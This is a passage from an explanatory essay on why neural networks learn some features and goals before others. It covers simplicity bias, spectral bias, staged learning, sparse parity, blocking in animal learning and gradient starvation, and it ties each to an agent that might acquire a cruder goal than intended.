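If a red-seeking policy and a cross-seeking policy both fit the training mazes, training would thus leave the odds between them as the network's design had set them. But many policies can pursue the same goal, so the odds of a goal depend on the combined probability of all the policies that pursue it. The rule also describes a learner that picks at random among all weight settings that fit the training data, which gradient descent only approximates. The experiments used labelled examples, so their results may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

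Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 input patterns and tested them on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any given training set. On simple target functions, the networks that started at σ = 8 made many more errors than those that started at σ = 1, although both fitted the training examples perfectly. The σ = 8 networks typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the σ = 1 networks typically learned simpler ones. Both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picks uniformly at random among the functions that fit does no better than chance on any target.

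The σ = 8 network was still far from unbiased. By their estimate, it gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability. This was too little because complex functions are so numerous. Roughly 2ᴷ functions have complexity *K*. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$, their combined probability is proportional to

$$2^{K} \times 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}.$$

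When α is 1, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. When α is 0.9, the functions at one level of complexity are together 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times more likely than the functions 100 bits simpler. The σ = 1 network was close to the balanced case.

With a balanced prior, the training data can determine how complex the learned function is. A function that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs has about a 1 in 850 chance (0.9⁶⁴) of fitting 64 random training examples, so the functions that do fit mostly have complexity close to the target's. Multiplying the measured prior by an estimate of this probability predicted the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned quite well.

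Changing σ alters both the prior and how gradient descent proceeds, which could confound the experiment. Mingard and colleagues partly addressed this with a calculation that used no gradient descent and gave closely similar results. They found the same pattern in larger networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, where raising σ made random networks more complex and trained ones less accurate. They could not calculate the likelihoods for those networks, so the evidence there relies on an analogy with the small case.

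### A property of the design

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) measured the bias toward simple functions across many network designs in *Neural Redshift*. They gave each network random weights, evaluated it on a grid of inputs and treated the outputs as an image. Smooth images contain mostly low frequencies, meaning slow changes from one point to the next, while rough images also contain high frequencies.

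| Component | Effect on the complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU activation | Low at any depth and any size of weights |
| Tanh, sine or Gaussian activation | Rises steeply with depth and with larger weights |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Lower |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's activity | Removes the effect of larger weights |
| Gating, which multiplies internal signals together | Higher |
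| More units per layer | None |

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. With random weights, it computes functions that look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but it is useless in practice. A learner needs some bias, though not necessarily towards simplicity.

A constant set by the designer can decide which of two cues a network uses. In one experiment, each image showed a handwritten digit beside a coloured band. The right answer rose with both the digit and the intensity of the colour, so a network could fit the training data with either. Teney and colleagues multiplied the signal before each activation function by a constant. With tanh, sine and Gaussian activations, a larger constant makes the random network more complex. When the constant was small, the trained networks relied on colour, which was the simpler cue and a shortcut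 in this task. They learned the digits better with a medium constant, but did worse on them again with a large one.

In a follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a computer to search for the best activation function for each task. For image classification, a search that began at the ReLU ended close to the GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. For tables of mixed data and for arithmetic with remainders, the search found irregular or wavy functions that allowed more complex solutions and performed better. Teney and colleagues infer that researchers arrived at today's components by trial and error, largely on image tasks. As in the selection of the fruit flies, a history of particular problems shaped the learner's bias before it met a new one.

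They also trained networks on collages that paired a handwritten digit with a photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks used only the digit, and their accuracy from the photograph alone was no better than chance. A different activation function made the networks rely more on the photograph. However, the search that found this function used collages in which only the photograph predicted the label, so the designer still supplied the information about which cue to prefer. With long enough training, the networks went back to relying mainly on the digit.

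Design choices other than the activation function matter too. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, studied networks that forecast sequences of measurements. A network that read its input in blocks of 16 values captured slow changes but largely missed fast ones. A version that read one value at a time could follow the fast changes.

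### Transformers and sensitive functions

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, also have a simplicity bias. Teney and colleagues (2024) generated text from untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, using new random weights for each sequence. The output was far more repetitive than random text. Replacing GPT-2's activation functions with ReLUs made the output even simpler, while using tanh or sine made it more complex.

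Researchers often describe this bias in terms of sensitivity, which is the number of bits in a given input that would each change the function's output if flipped alone. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) likens it to the smoothness of a continuous function. Parity, which reports whether the number of ones is even, has the greatest possible sensitivity because every flip changes the answer. Some weights let a transformer represent parity, but in practice training does not find them. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) offers a reason. Weights that fit a highly sensitive function must lie in a very steep valley of the loss, where a small change to the weights ruins the fit.

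*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with probability 1, a transformer with random weights has many inputs of sensitivity zero once the inputs are long enough. At these inputs, flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Functions that lack such inputs, including parity, therefore occupy a share of the weight space that shrinks toward zero as inputs get longer. The number of functions of each kind doesn't fully explain this bias, because a function drawn uniformly at random has at least one such input only about 63% of the time.

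The theorem covers only sufficiently long inputs and gives no minimum length. It also rules out the function that copies the first bit, which transformers learn reliably at moderate lengths. The training experiments are better evidence about practice. In them, transformers learned the first-bit function and majority (whether most bits are ones) but failed on parity.

A bias towards insensitive functions can also lead a network to learn the wrong rule when its inputs contain errors. If noise flips some input bits, the best prediction from the corrupted input is, on average, less sensitive than the true rule. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that transformers trained on such data generally fail to learn the true rule when it is a randomly chosen function of a few bits. An agent trained on noisy sensor data might therefore acquire a cruder goal than its designer intended, even though the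 data contain enough information to recover the intended goal.

### Measures of simplicity that disagree

Description length, frequency and sensitivity are different quantities, and so is the number of linear regions, the flat pieces that make up the function of a ReLU network. In random networks the measures tend to rise and fall together. Valle Pérez and colleagues found this for compressibility, sensitivity and the size of the smallest logical formula, and Teney and colleagues for compressibility and frequency. But a correlation across thousands of random functions says little about two particular ones. Three functions of 101 bits illustrate the problem:

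| Function | Rule in words | Average sensitivity | Inputs with sensitivity zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Is the number of ones even? | 101 | None |
| First | Is the first bit 1? | 1 | None |
| Majority | Are most bits 1? | 8.0 | 84% |

First, Majority and parity each take only a few words to state, but which is simplest depends on the measure. First has the lowest average sensitivity, while Majority has the largest share of inputs at which no single flip changes the output. On that second measure, First is no simpler than parity. How simple an agent's goal is could also depend on the measure. "Press the button if the number of crosses is odd" is as short as "press it if most objects are crosses", but it would probably be much harder for a transformer to learn.

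Measures of complexity for continuous functions also conflict. Total variation, which Teney and colleagues used in 2025, adds up the output's rises and falls along a path through the inputs. On the interval from 0 to 1, the straight line 100*x* has a total variation of 100, while a zigzag with ten teeth of height 1 has a total variation of only 20. Yet the zigzag has twenty linear regions to the line's one, and much higher frequencies.

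Different measures of simplicity bias can give different results for the same network, so they are not interchangeable. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) gradually smoothed the activation functions of CLIP, a large model that matches images to text, which should have strengthened its simplicity bias. A measure based on total variation stayed between 0.31 and 0.32 throughout. Their own measure, which divides the model's response to low frequencies by its response to high ones, rose from 1.59 to 2.42, though it rose less steadily in a larger version of the model. The claim that "networks prefer simple goals" therefore can't be tested without specifying the measure. For a particular pair of goals, it is safer to measure how much training each one takes.

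### Whether training erases the bias

The bias of random networks matters here only if it survives training. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer network to classify small photographs, starting with weights at 25 different scales. With small steps of plain gradient descent on batches of 128 images, the networks fitted at least 99.5% of the training images at every scale, but accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for many times longer hardly changed this gap. With Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight, the gap shrank to 4.3 percentage points. With a standard recipe that included larger steps and weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, the gap disappeared and accuracy reached 94.2%.

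A network with two weights shows how training can preserve a trace of its start. Suppose it multiplies its input *x* by *a* and then by *b*, and the loss is (*abx* − *y*)². In very small steps of gradient descent,

$$\frac{d(a^2)}{dt} = \frac{d(b^2)}{dt} = -4ab\,x\,(abx - y),$$

so the difference *a*² − *b*² never changes. If the right product is 1, a network that starts with positive weights and a difference of 0 ends at *a* = *b* = 1, while one that starts with a difference of 8 ends near *a* = 2.85 and *b* = 0.35. Both compute the same function, but in a larger network such leftovers can change the answers to new inputs. Weight decay steadily wears the difference away.

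Das and colleagues conclude that the preference for simplicity that matters in practice comes more from these pressures during training than from the random starting network. Their results support the narrower claim that good training recipes erase the effect of the scale of the starting weights. The networks used batch normalisation, which rescales activity inside the network and so largely cancels the effect of larger weights on the function it computes. Changing the scale may therefore have altered the pace of training more than the prior. If networks reach the same accuracy from every starting scale, their shared design could still be the reason.

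Teney and colleagues tested that possibility more directly in 2024. They took a network design biased towards simplicity, set its weights so that it already computed a complex function, and trained it from there. The trained network did not end up with a complex solution. The bias of a design can therefore persist even when training erases the effect of the starting weights, although training adds another bias because networks learn some features before others. Marty and colleagues argue that more data can also change the outcome if a complex rule fits better. When two goals fit the data equally well, however, the design's bias remains.

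## Why training learns some features before others

Gradient descent updates all of a network's weights at every step, but the network learns some features far sooner than others. An agent might learn to respond to an object's colour within a few hundred steps but need tens of thousands to respond to its shape, even if both were equally useful. If training stopped in between, the agent's goal would depend on colour alone.

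### A separate speed for each feature

A model with two weights is enough to produce such a gap. Suppose it reads two lamps and outputs *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. The bright lamp's signal *x*₁ is +1 or −1, the faint lamp's signal *x*₂ is +0.1 or −0.1, and the lamps vary independently. The right answer is *x*₁ + 10*x*₂, so each lamp contributes +1 or −1 to it and they matter equally. If the loss is half the average squared error and the steps are small, the error due to each lamp shrinks exponentially:

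$$\text{error}_i(t) = \text{error}_i(0)\, e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}.$$

Here η is the step size, *t* is the number of steps, and λ is the average of the lamp's squared signal, which is 1 for the bright lamp and 0.01 for the faint one. The number of steps needed to cut an error a hundredfold is ln(100)/(ηλ), or about 4.6/(ηλ). With η = 0.01, that is about 460 steps for the bright lamp and 46,000 for the faint one. By step 460, the faint lamp's error has fallen by only 4.5%. The faint signal is ten times weaker but takes a hundred times as many steps to learn, because a weaker signal both makes the slope for its weight smaller and reduces how much a change in that weight affects the output.

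A large network behaves like this model as long as its weights move only slightly, because its output then changes almost in proportion to the change in the weights. The neural tangent kernel corresponds to the lamps' brightness. For each pair of training examples, it measures how much a step that corrects the output on one example also moves the output on the other. The kernel's eigenvectors are patterns of error across the examples that shrink without changing shape. Each pattern shrinks at a rate given by its eigenvalue λ, and the formula above applies to each separately. The formula is exact only if the kernel stays fixed during training, which happens in the limit of infinitely wide networks.

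A pattern of error shrinks quickly when corrections to different examples reinforce one another. This can happen because many examples share a feature, as Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) show for networks without activation functions in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. They assume that the examples form clusters, each scattered around a different centre. If the centres lie at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from the origin, a cluster's eigenvalue is its share of the data plus the scatter σ². With σ² = 0.05, a cluster holding 95% of the examples has an eigenvalue of 1.0 and one holding 5% has an eigenvalue of 0.1, so the network learns to use the larger cluster ten times faster.

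Longer training does not fully close this gap. In the same example, the best possible linear fit gives the common cluster a weight of 0.95 and the rare one a weight of 0.50. Because of scatter, any large weight adds error, and a rare cluster contributes too little to the total error for a closer fit to make up for this. Lim and colleagues also examined a small image network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds on photographs where 95% of the birds appeared against their usual background. The features with large eigenvalues depended on the background.

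### Smooth functions before jagged ones

Examples can also reinforce one another because they are similar. In a simple case, inputs are arranged in a ring, and correcting the output at one input by 1 unit also moves the output at each neighbour by 0.45 units in the same direction. If every output is too low by the same amount, each gets its own correction plus those from both neighbours, a total of 1 + 0.45 + 0.45 = 1.9 units. If the outputs are alternately too low and too high by that amount, the neighbours' corrections push the wrong way, leaving 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 units. The uniform error therefore shrinks 19 times as fast as the alternating one.

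Most common networks tend to generalise between similar inputs, so they learn the low frequencies of a function before the high ones. Researchers call this spectral bias. Many network designs are also biased towards low frequencies before training, but spectral bias refers to the order in which networks learn frequencies during training.

Frequency in an image describes how brightness changes across the picture, not how the network's output changes between pictures. Networks can favour low frequencies in this sense too. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained networks on images that differ mainly in texture, such as tissue samples and textiles. The networks relied mostly on a few of the lowest frequencies, which carry background features such as shading. When the researchers removed these frequencies from both the training and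 test images, accuracy rose by up to 10%, because the finer detail was a better guide. The networks may have relied on low frequencies because these hold most of an image's energy.

### Averages before correlations

The order of learning can also follow the statistics of the data. The simplest statistic of a class of images is its mean, the average brightness at each pixel. Covariance is the next simplest and measures which pairs of pixels brighten and darken together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels at once and capture structures such as edges.

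Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, proposed that networks use simpler statistics of their data, such as the mean, before higher-order ones. They first trained a single unit to separate two classes of points that filled two rectangles. Its weights initially pointed from one class mean towards the other, then adjusted for covariance, and finally shifted towards the best boundary, which depends on higher-order statistics. The boundary was a straight line throughout, so the unit's function never became more complex, even though it used increasingly complex properties of the data.

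In the first stage, the weights are small, so the unit's output is nearly proportional to its input. The slope for each weight therefore depends mainly on how its input correlates with the label. For two classes, that correlation is the difference between the class means. Products of several inputs affect the slope only as the weights grow.

Refinetti and colleagues tested whether a deep network goes through the same stages by training an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained identical copies on imitations of the photographs and tested all the networks on real photographs. One set of imitations matched only the means and covariances of each class and looked like coloured fog. For about 50 steps, the network trained on this set did as well as the one trained on photographs. Networks trained on two more realistic sets matched the photograph-trained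 network for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training on real images and testing on altered ones. They edited images of one class to have the mean and covariance of another. After about 1,000 steps, one type of network assigned more than 40% of the edited images to the class whose statistics they had been given, compared with 10% for random guessing. With further training, the networks became less sensitive to these statistics, and their accuracy on such images often fell below chance. Networks therefore do not always keep relying on a rule they learned early.

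In text, the frequencies of single words and short sequences take the place of means and covariances, and Belrose and colleagues proved that the two kinds of statistics are equivalent. Language models should therefore predict the next word from the frequencies of single words at first, then of pairs, then of longer sequences. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, confirmed this in 1,418 training snapshots of models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights. The models came from three families of design, one of them the transformer. In every family, the predictions first resembled single-word frequencies, then shifted towards the frequencies of pairs and longer sequences. At some points in training, word frequency, sequence frequency and similarity of meaning to the preceding words together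 explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions.

*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) shows that how hard a statistic is to learn depends on the rest of the data. Any image is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks fall). In small patches of texture, the amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, while the phases encode edges and other higher-order structure. Ricci and colleagues trained a network to distinguish cotton from lace, then tested it on images whose phases they had swapped between the classes. Early in training, the swap made little difference, so the network was using only amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped images, which means it had begun to use phases.

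They also proved how many training examples a single unit needs to learn a difference that lies only in the phases. If all the waves are equally strong on average, the unit needs more than about *N*³ examples for inputs with *N* pixels. For a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, *N*³ is about 17 million. If the amplitudes fall off with frequency as they do in natural images, the number needed may grow only slightly faster than *N*. This falloff makes the phase difference much easier to learn, even though the amplitudes are the same in both classes and so can't be used to tell them apart.

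### Learning in stages

In the kernel picture, each error falls fastest at the very start of training and then levels off. Real training often looks different, with long plateaus in the loss separated by sudden drops. Such plateaus appear in even the two-weight network from the previous section, which multiplies its input first by *a* and then by *b*. Suppose that one such pair of weights handles each feature, that *s* is the strength of the feature's correlation with the right answer, and that *a* and *b* start out equal. The product *u* = *ab* should reach *s*, and under small steps of gradient descent it grows as

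$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2\eta\, u\,(s-u).$$

*u* grows very slowly when it is close to zero. The kernel for this pair is proportional to *a*² + *b*² = 2*u*, so learning speeds up as the network learns the feature, whereas the linearised picture treats the speed as fixed. The table gives the learning times for a strong and a weak feature when both products start at one millionth and η is 1.

| Progress | Strong feature (*s* = 1) | Weak feature (*s* = 0.5) |
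|---|---|---|
| 10% learned | 5.8 | 10.9 |
| 50% learned | 6.9 | 13.1 |
| 90% learned | 8.0 | 15.3 |

The network has nearly finished learning the strong feature before it makes visible progress on the weak one, and the loss hardly changes between times 8.0 and 10.9. If the products start at 0.1 instead, the strong feature is half learned at time 1.1 and the weak one at 1.4, so the stages almost merge.

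During a plateau, the weights are near a saddle, a point where the loss has zero slope but still decreases in some direction, like a mountain pass. Training that moves from one saddle to the next is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) explains why each stage adds complexity. If two hidden units have identical weights, gradient descent changes them identically, so they stay identical and act as one. A wide network can therefore spend a long time near each saddle, computing a function that a smaller network could express. It escapes when one more unit, or a few more, begins to compute something different. A function is simpler in this sense if it needs fewer units. Depending on the architecture, a unit may be a hidden neuron, an image filter or an attention head, the part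 of a transformer that selects which inputs to combine.

Zhang and colleagues found two causes of the stages. In networks without activation functions, the stages arise from the data, because some features correlate more strongly with the answer than others. In a simplified attention network, they arise from chance differences in the starting weights, because the unit with the largest weights grows fastest. Consistent with this, when the researchers made all the correlations equally strong, the plateaus between stages vanished in the networks without activation functions but only became shorter in the attention network. Adding units shortened the plateaus only in the attention network.

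Not every network learns in stages. Large random starting weights generally prevent stages, and networks with the tanh activation function probably lack them too. The analysis of how training moves between saddles covers only two-layer networks, although simulations of many deeper networks look similar. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, proved part of the result for deep networks. When deep networks start from small weights, a single direction in the deeper layers dominates the best route away from the first saddle. Other researchers have reported similar stages in reinforcement learning, which neither theory covers.

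Because networks learn in stages, the length of training matters. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, a 2026 paper on language models, warns that a network that stays too long at one saddle point may stop improving before it learns the more complex features. A designer who sees the loss level off could think learning has finished and keep an agent that has acquired only the simpler goal.

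### A short rule that is hard to learn

Parity takes only a few words to state, yet the transformers in the earlier experiments failed to learn it. A small example shows why. Suppose an agent earns a reward for approaching an object that is either red or a cross, but not both. Red rings and blue crosses earn the reward, while red crosses and blue rings don't. Half the objects of each colour and each shape earn the reward, so neither colour nor shape alone predicts it, although the two together determine it.

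In the general problem, called sparse parity, the input is a string of *n* random bits, and the answer is whether an even number of *k* particular bits are ones. With *n* = 30 and *k* = 3, there are 4,060 possible choices of the three bits, so specifying the rule takes only about 12 bits of information. Each example rules out about half of the wrong choices, so a learner that could check every choice would need only a dozen or two examples. Gradient descent instead relies on partly correct guesses doing better than wrong ones, but here a guess that includes two of the three bits correlates with the answer no better than a guess that includes none.

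*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) calculates how weak the remaining signal is for a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1. The average slopes for the relevant bits differ from those for the irrelevant bits by on the order of $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, or roughly 1/30 when *n* = 30 and *k* = 3. Averaging over *m* examples leaves random variation of about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so detecting the difference takes on the order of 900 examples. Each additional relevant bit multiplies that number by about 30.

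| What the task requires | How it grows |
|---|---|
| Examples that contain enough information to identify the rule | About *k* log *n* |
| Steps of gradient descent with a constant level of noise | At least about *nᵏ*, up to a constant factor in the exponent |

The lower bound on steps applies to any network design. Barak and colleagues found that real networks come close to it on small problems. They tested 15 network configurations on inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits, of which 2, 3 or 4 were relevant. With the best of four step sizes, every configuration solved every problem within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 random starts. On larger problems, the number of steps grew faster than the pattern on small problems predicts.

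Accuracy usually stayed at chance for a long time, then rose suddenly to 100%. In a million trials, no network succeeded unusually early, so the networks were not searching at random before the rise. Their weights moved steadily towards the solution while accuracy stayed flat. Behavioural tests of an agent could likewise miss a goal that training was about to produce.

Narrow networks can learn sparse parity only because training changes the features they compute, and therefore their kernel. Barak and colleagues proved that if the kernel of such a network stays fixed, there are some parities it cannot fit. To fit them all with a fixed kernel, the network must be far larger, with a size that grows roughly as *n* raised to a power proportional to *k*.

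Parity is also hard only for some learners. When the answers contain no errors, solving simultaneous equations finds the relevant bits quickly. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a proof by Han and Ghoshdastidar that a single attention head can efficiently find the relevant bits when a comparable network of plain layers cannot. Although parity has a short description, prequential coding would reflect its difficulty, because every poor prediction during the plateau adds to the sum.

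### Simple patterns or frequent ones

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) offer another way to read much of this evidence. In *Position*, a paper calling for a science of how training produces behaviour, they discuss spectral bias and the ordering of statistics as separate phenomena and ask whether one explanation could cover both. They suggest that networks may learn whatever patterns occur most often, and that nature, or the way people collect data, may make simple patterns the most common.

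The evidence from language models is especially open to this reading. A pair of words can never occur more often than either word alone, so single words are both simpler and more frequent than pairs. The kernel account also includes frequency, since larger clusters have larger eigenvalues. If the bright and faint lamps were each lit only some of the time, each lamp's λ would be its squared brightness times the share of examples in which it was lit. The faint lamp would have to be lit a hundred times as often as the bright one for the model to learn both at the same speed.

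But frequency cannot be the whole explanation. The parity rule holds in every training example, and the bits are random, so no pattern among them is more common than another. Networks still need far longer to learn this rule than one that copies a single bit. Ricci and colleagues also changed how quickly a unit could learn from phases without making the informative phases more common.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, a 2020 paper, comes closer to a direct comparison. It describes networks trained on data in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling the complex features left the networks' accuracy perfect, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance. The experiment does not fully rule out frequency as an explanation. Every feature was present in every example, but some of the complex features divided their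 values into five or seven bands, so the networks had fewer examples of each band to learn from than of either side of a simple threshold.

A cleaner experiment would vary simplicity and frequency independently. Each input could be a string of random bits with a marker showing which of two rules gives the answer. One rule would copy a single bit, and the other would take the parity of three different bits. The experimenter would change how often each rule applied and record which one the network learned first.

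| Share of examples: copying / parity | If only frequency matters | If only simplicity matters |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | Copying first | Copying first |
| 50% / 50% | Both together | Copying first |
| 10% / 90% | Parity first | Copying first |

Natural data mostly resemble the first row, where the explanations agree. The results on parity make a tie in the second row very unlikely. Extending the third row to more extreme shares would show how much extra frequency offsets a given difference in difficulty. To learn how much frequency affects the order in which language models learn patterns, researchers could add invented words to the training text. Some would be predictable from the previous word and others only from a combination of several earlier words, with both kinds of pattern equally common.

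The answer would affect what a designer can do about an unwanted goal. If frequency alone determined which goal an agent learns first, the designer could get the agent to learn the intended goal first by showing it more situations that require that goal. If difficulty also matters, the intended goal may need to be many times more common in training than an easier unwanted one. In the red-cross mazes, redness and the cross shape appear together in every maze, so frequency gives no obvious reason to prefer either feature.

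## What happens when two cues predict the same outcome

In the two-lamp model, the faint lamp eventually gained its full weight because the lamps varied independently and only the faint one could remove its own part of the error. Redness and the cross shape do not vary independently in the training mazes. When two cues always appear together, either can remove the whole error, so the one the network learns faster leaves less error for the other to correct.

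### Overshadowing and blocking

Cues compete in animal learning too. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* gives the example of a squirrel that often finds fruit under a tree with a distinctive shape. In one season the tree also gives off a strong smell, and the squirrel learns to find the fruit by smell. When the smell is gone, the squirrel fails to recognise the tree. Psychologists call this overshadowing, meaning that an animal learns less about a cue when a more salient one accompanies it.

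A related effect, called blocking, depends on which cue the animal learned about first. In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin trained animals with one cue until they had learned that it signalled the outcome, then added a second cue. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* explains that animals typically learn little about the second cue, even if the outcome has followed it as often as in an ordinary experiment. Kamin proposed that animals learn only when an outcome surprises them.

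Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, turned this idea into a formula:

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i\,\beta\,\Big(\lambda - \sum_j V_j\Big).$$

*Vᵢ* is the strength of the association between cue *i* and the outcome, and Δ*Vᵢ* is its change on one trial. The learning rate α*ᵢ* depends on the cue's salience, and β depends on the outcome. λ is the total strength that the outcome can support, and the sum runs over all the cues present on that trial. The difference in brackets is the prediction error. All the cues share this error, whereas each cue had its own in the simpler rule used earlier to describe prepared learning. *How common is a common error term?* describes the shared error as the model's defining feature.

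Suppose that λ and β are both 1, and that two cues with learning rates of 0.5 and 0.1 always appear together.

| After trial | Salient cue | Faint cue | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Many | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

Every trial adds five times as much strength to the salient cue as to the faint one, so the salient cue ends with five sixths of the total and the faint cue with one sixth. The faint cue's strength would pass 0.9 after 22 trials if it were trained alone, and would eventually approach 1. When the two are trained together, it stops at 0.17, and further training changes nothing because no error remains.

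The formula also produces blocking. If the first cue already has a strength of 1 when the second cue is added, the error is zero and the second cue gains no strength. This holds no matter how much fainter the first cue is than the second.

A less obvious prediction is that an association can weaken even while the outcome keeps following the cue. If an animal learns about two cues separately until each has a strength of 1, the cues predict an outcome of 2 when presented together. The actual outcome is still 1, so the error is −1 and both associations should weaken. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* describes Rescorla's discovery of this effect, called overexpectation. A rule that calculated a separate error for each cue could not explain it.

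The formula is an approximation. Pearce and Hall (1980) contrast theories like this one, in which a predicted outcome loses its ability to produce learning, with theories in which the cue loses effectiveness. Blocking is also less reliable than textbooks suggest. *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect* notes that some researchers have had difficulty replicating it in rats.

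### From shared error to gradient starvation

The Rescorla-Wagner rule has the same form as gradient descent on squared error. Braun (2020), in *Lecture 9*, writes the animal's prediction as a weighted sum of the cues, $v = \sum_i w_i u_i$, and the prediction error as $\delta = r - v$, where *r* is the outcome. If the loss is ½(*r* − *v*)², its slope with respect to *wᵢ* is −δ*uᵢ*, so a step of gradient descent changes the weight by

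$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,\delta\,u_i.$$

An agent learns faster from cues with stronger signals. If a cue's signal has strength *a*, one step changes its weight by ηδ*a* and its contribution to the prediction by ηδ*a*², so the learning rate α corresponds to η*a*². If the bright and faint lamps always agreed, with signals of 1 and 0.1, the bright lamp would contribute 100/101 of the prediction, or about 99%.

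A small difference in strength can also decide an agent's behaviour completely. Suppose an agent approaches whichever object has the highest score, and redness adds five sixths to the score while a cross shape adds one sixth. Given a choice between a red ring and a blue cross, it will choose the ring every time, even though it has learned something about crosses.

Most classification networks use the loss −log *p* instead of squared error, where *p* is the probability the network gives the right class. If there are two classes and the right one gets a score *z*, then $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the slope of the loss with respect to the score is −(1 − *p*). The slope has size 0.5 at a score of 0 and 0.0067 at a score of 5. Once an easy feature has raised the score to 5, the training signal for any other feature in the same example is about 75 times weaker than at the start.

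*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described how frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues gave a more general definition in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), under which one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified case with a very wide network, a fixed kernel, and two features of unequal strength whose examples partly overlap.

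In one experiment, researchers trained a network to separate two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to some of the points. Longer training, several standard ways of discouraging overfitting and a different network design all failed to restore the curved boundary.

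Pezeshki and colleagues compare the problem to a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network that learns to follow the arrows stops making errors, so it has no errors left to learn chess from, even though the book contains all the information it would need.

Spectral decoupling, a proposed remedy, adds a penalty on the square of the network's score. This penalizes very confident answers, so examples that the easy feature already classifies correctly keep producing a gradient. The experiment used handwritten digits coloured red or green, and the network had to tell low digits from high ones. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them, while colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images. In the test images, colour matched the label only 10% of the time. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test images,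 and one trained with the penalty scored 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits.

The penalised network had still learned about colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, both networks scored 9.4%. But the penalised network's predictions from colour were less confident, and it had learned enough about shape to classify by shape when the two cues conflicted.

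In a test on celebrity photographs, where almost everyone with blond hair was a woman, a version of the penalty raised accuracy on blond men from 40% to 83%. That version had four settings, and in the digit test Pezeshki and colleagues used the test images to choose the settings. The results show that gradient descent can learn both features, but a designer who didn't know which shortcut to check for might not find the right settings.

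Limiting confidence does not always remove the advantage of a shortcut. Lim and colleagues prove that in linear networks, a very strong confidence penalty moves the class boundary to where training on squared error would have put it, and squared error also favours common shortcuts.

### A digit beside a photograph

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* gives a stark example of one cue displacing another. Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset to a small photograph from CIFAR-10. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these pairs, then randomised one half at a time.

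Randomising the digits made the networks' outputs no better than a random shuffle of their original outputs. Randomising the photographs had almost no effect, even on the networks' confidence. Yet the photographs were learnable, since one of the four network designs reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

Two common remedies, ensembling and adversarial training, did not get the networks to use the complex features. Ensembling combines the predictions of several separately trained networks, but each network had learned the same simple feature. Adversarial training, in which the network also trains on inputs altered slightly to make it fail, only made the networks somewhat harder to fool.

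*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) repeated the experiment with two networks, one trained with an extra preference for simple functions. The networks were about 48% accurate with random digits and about 99.9% accurate with random photographs.

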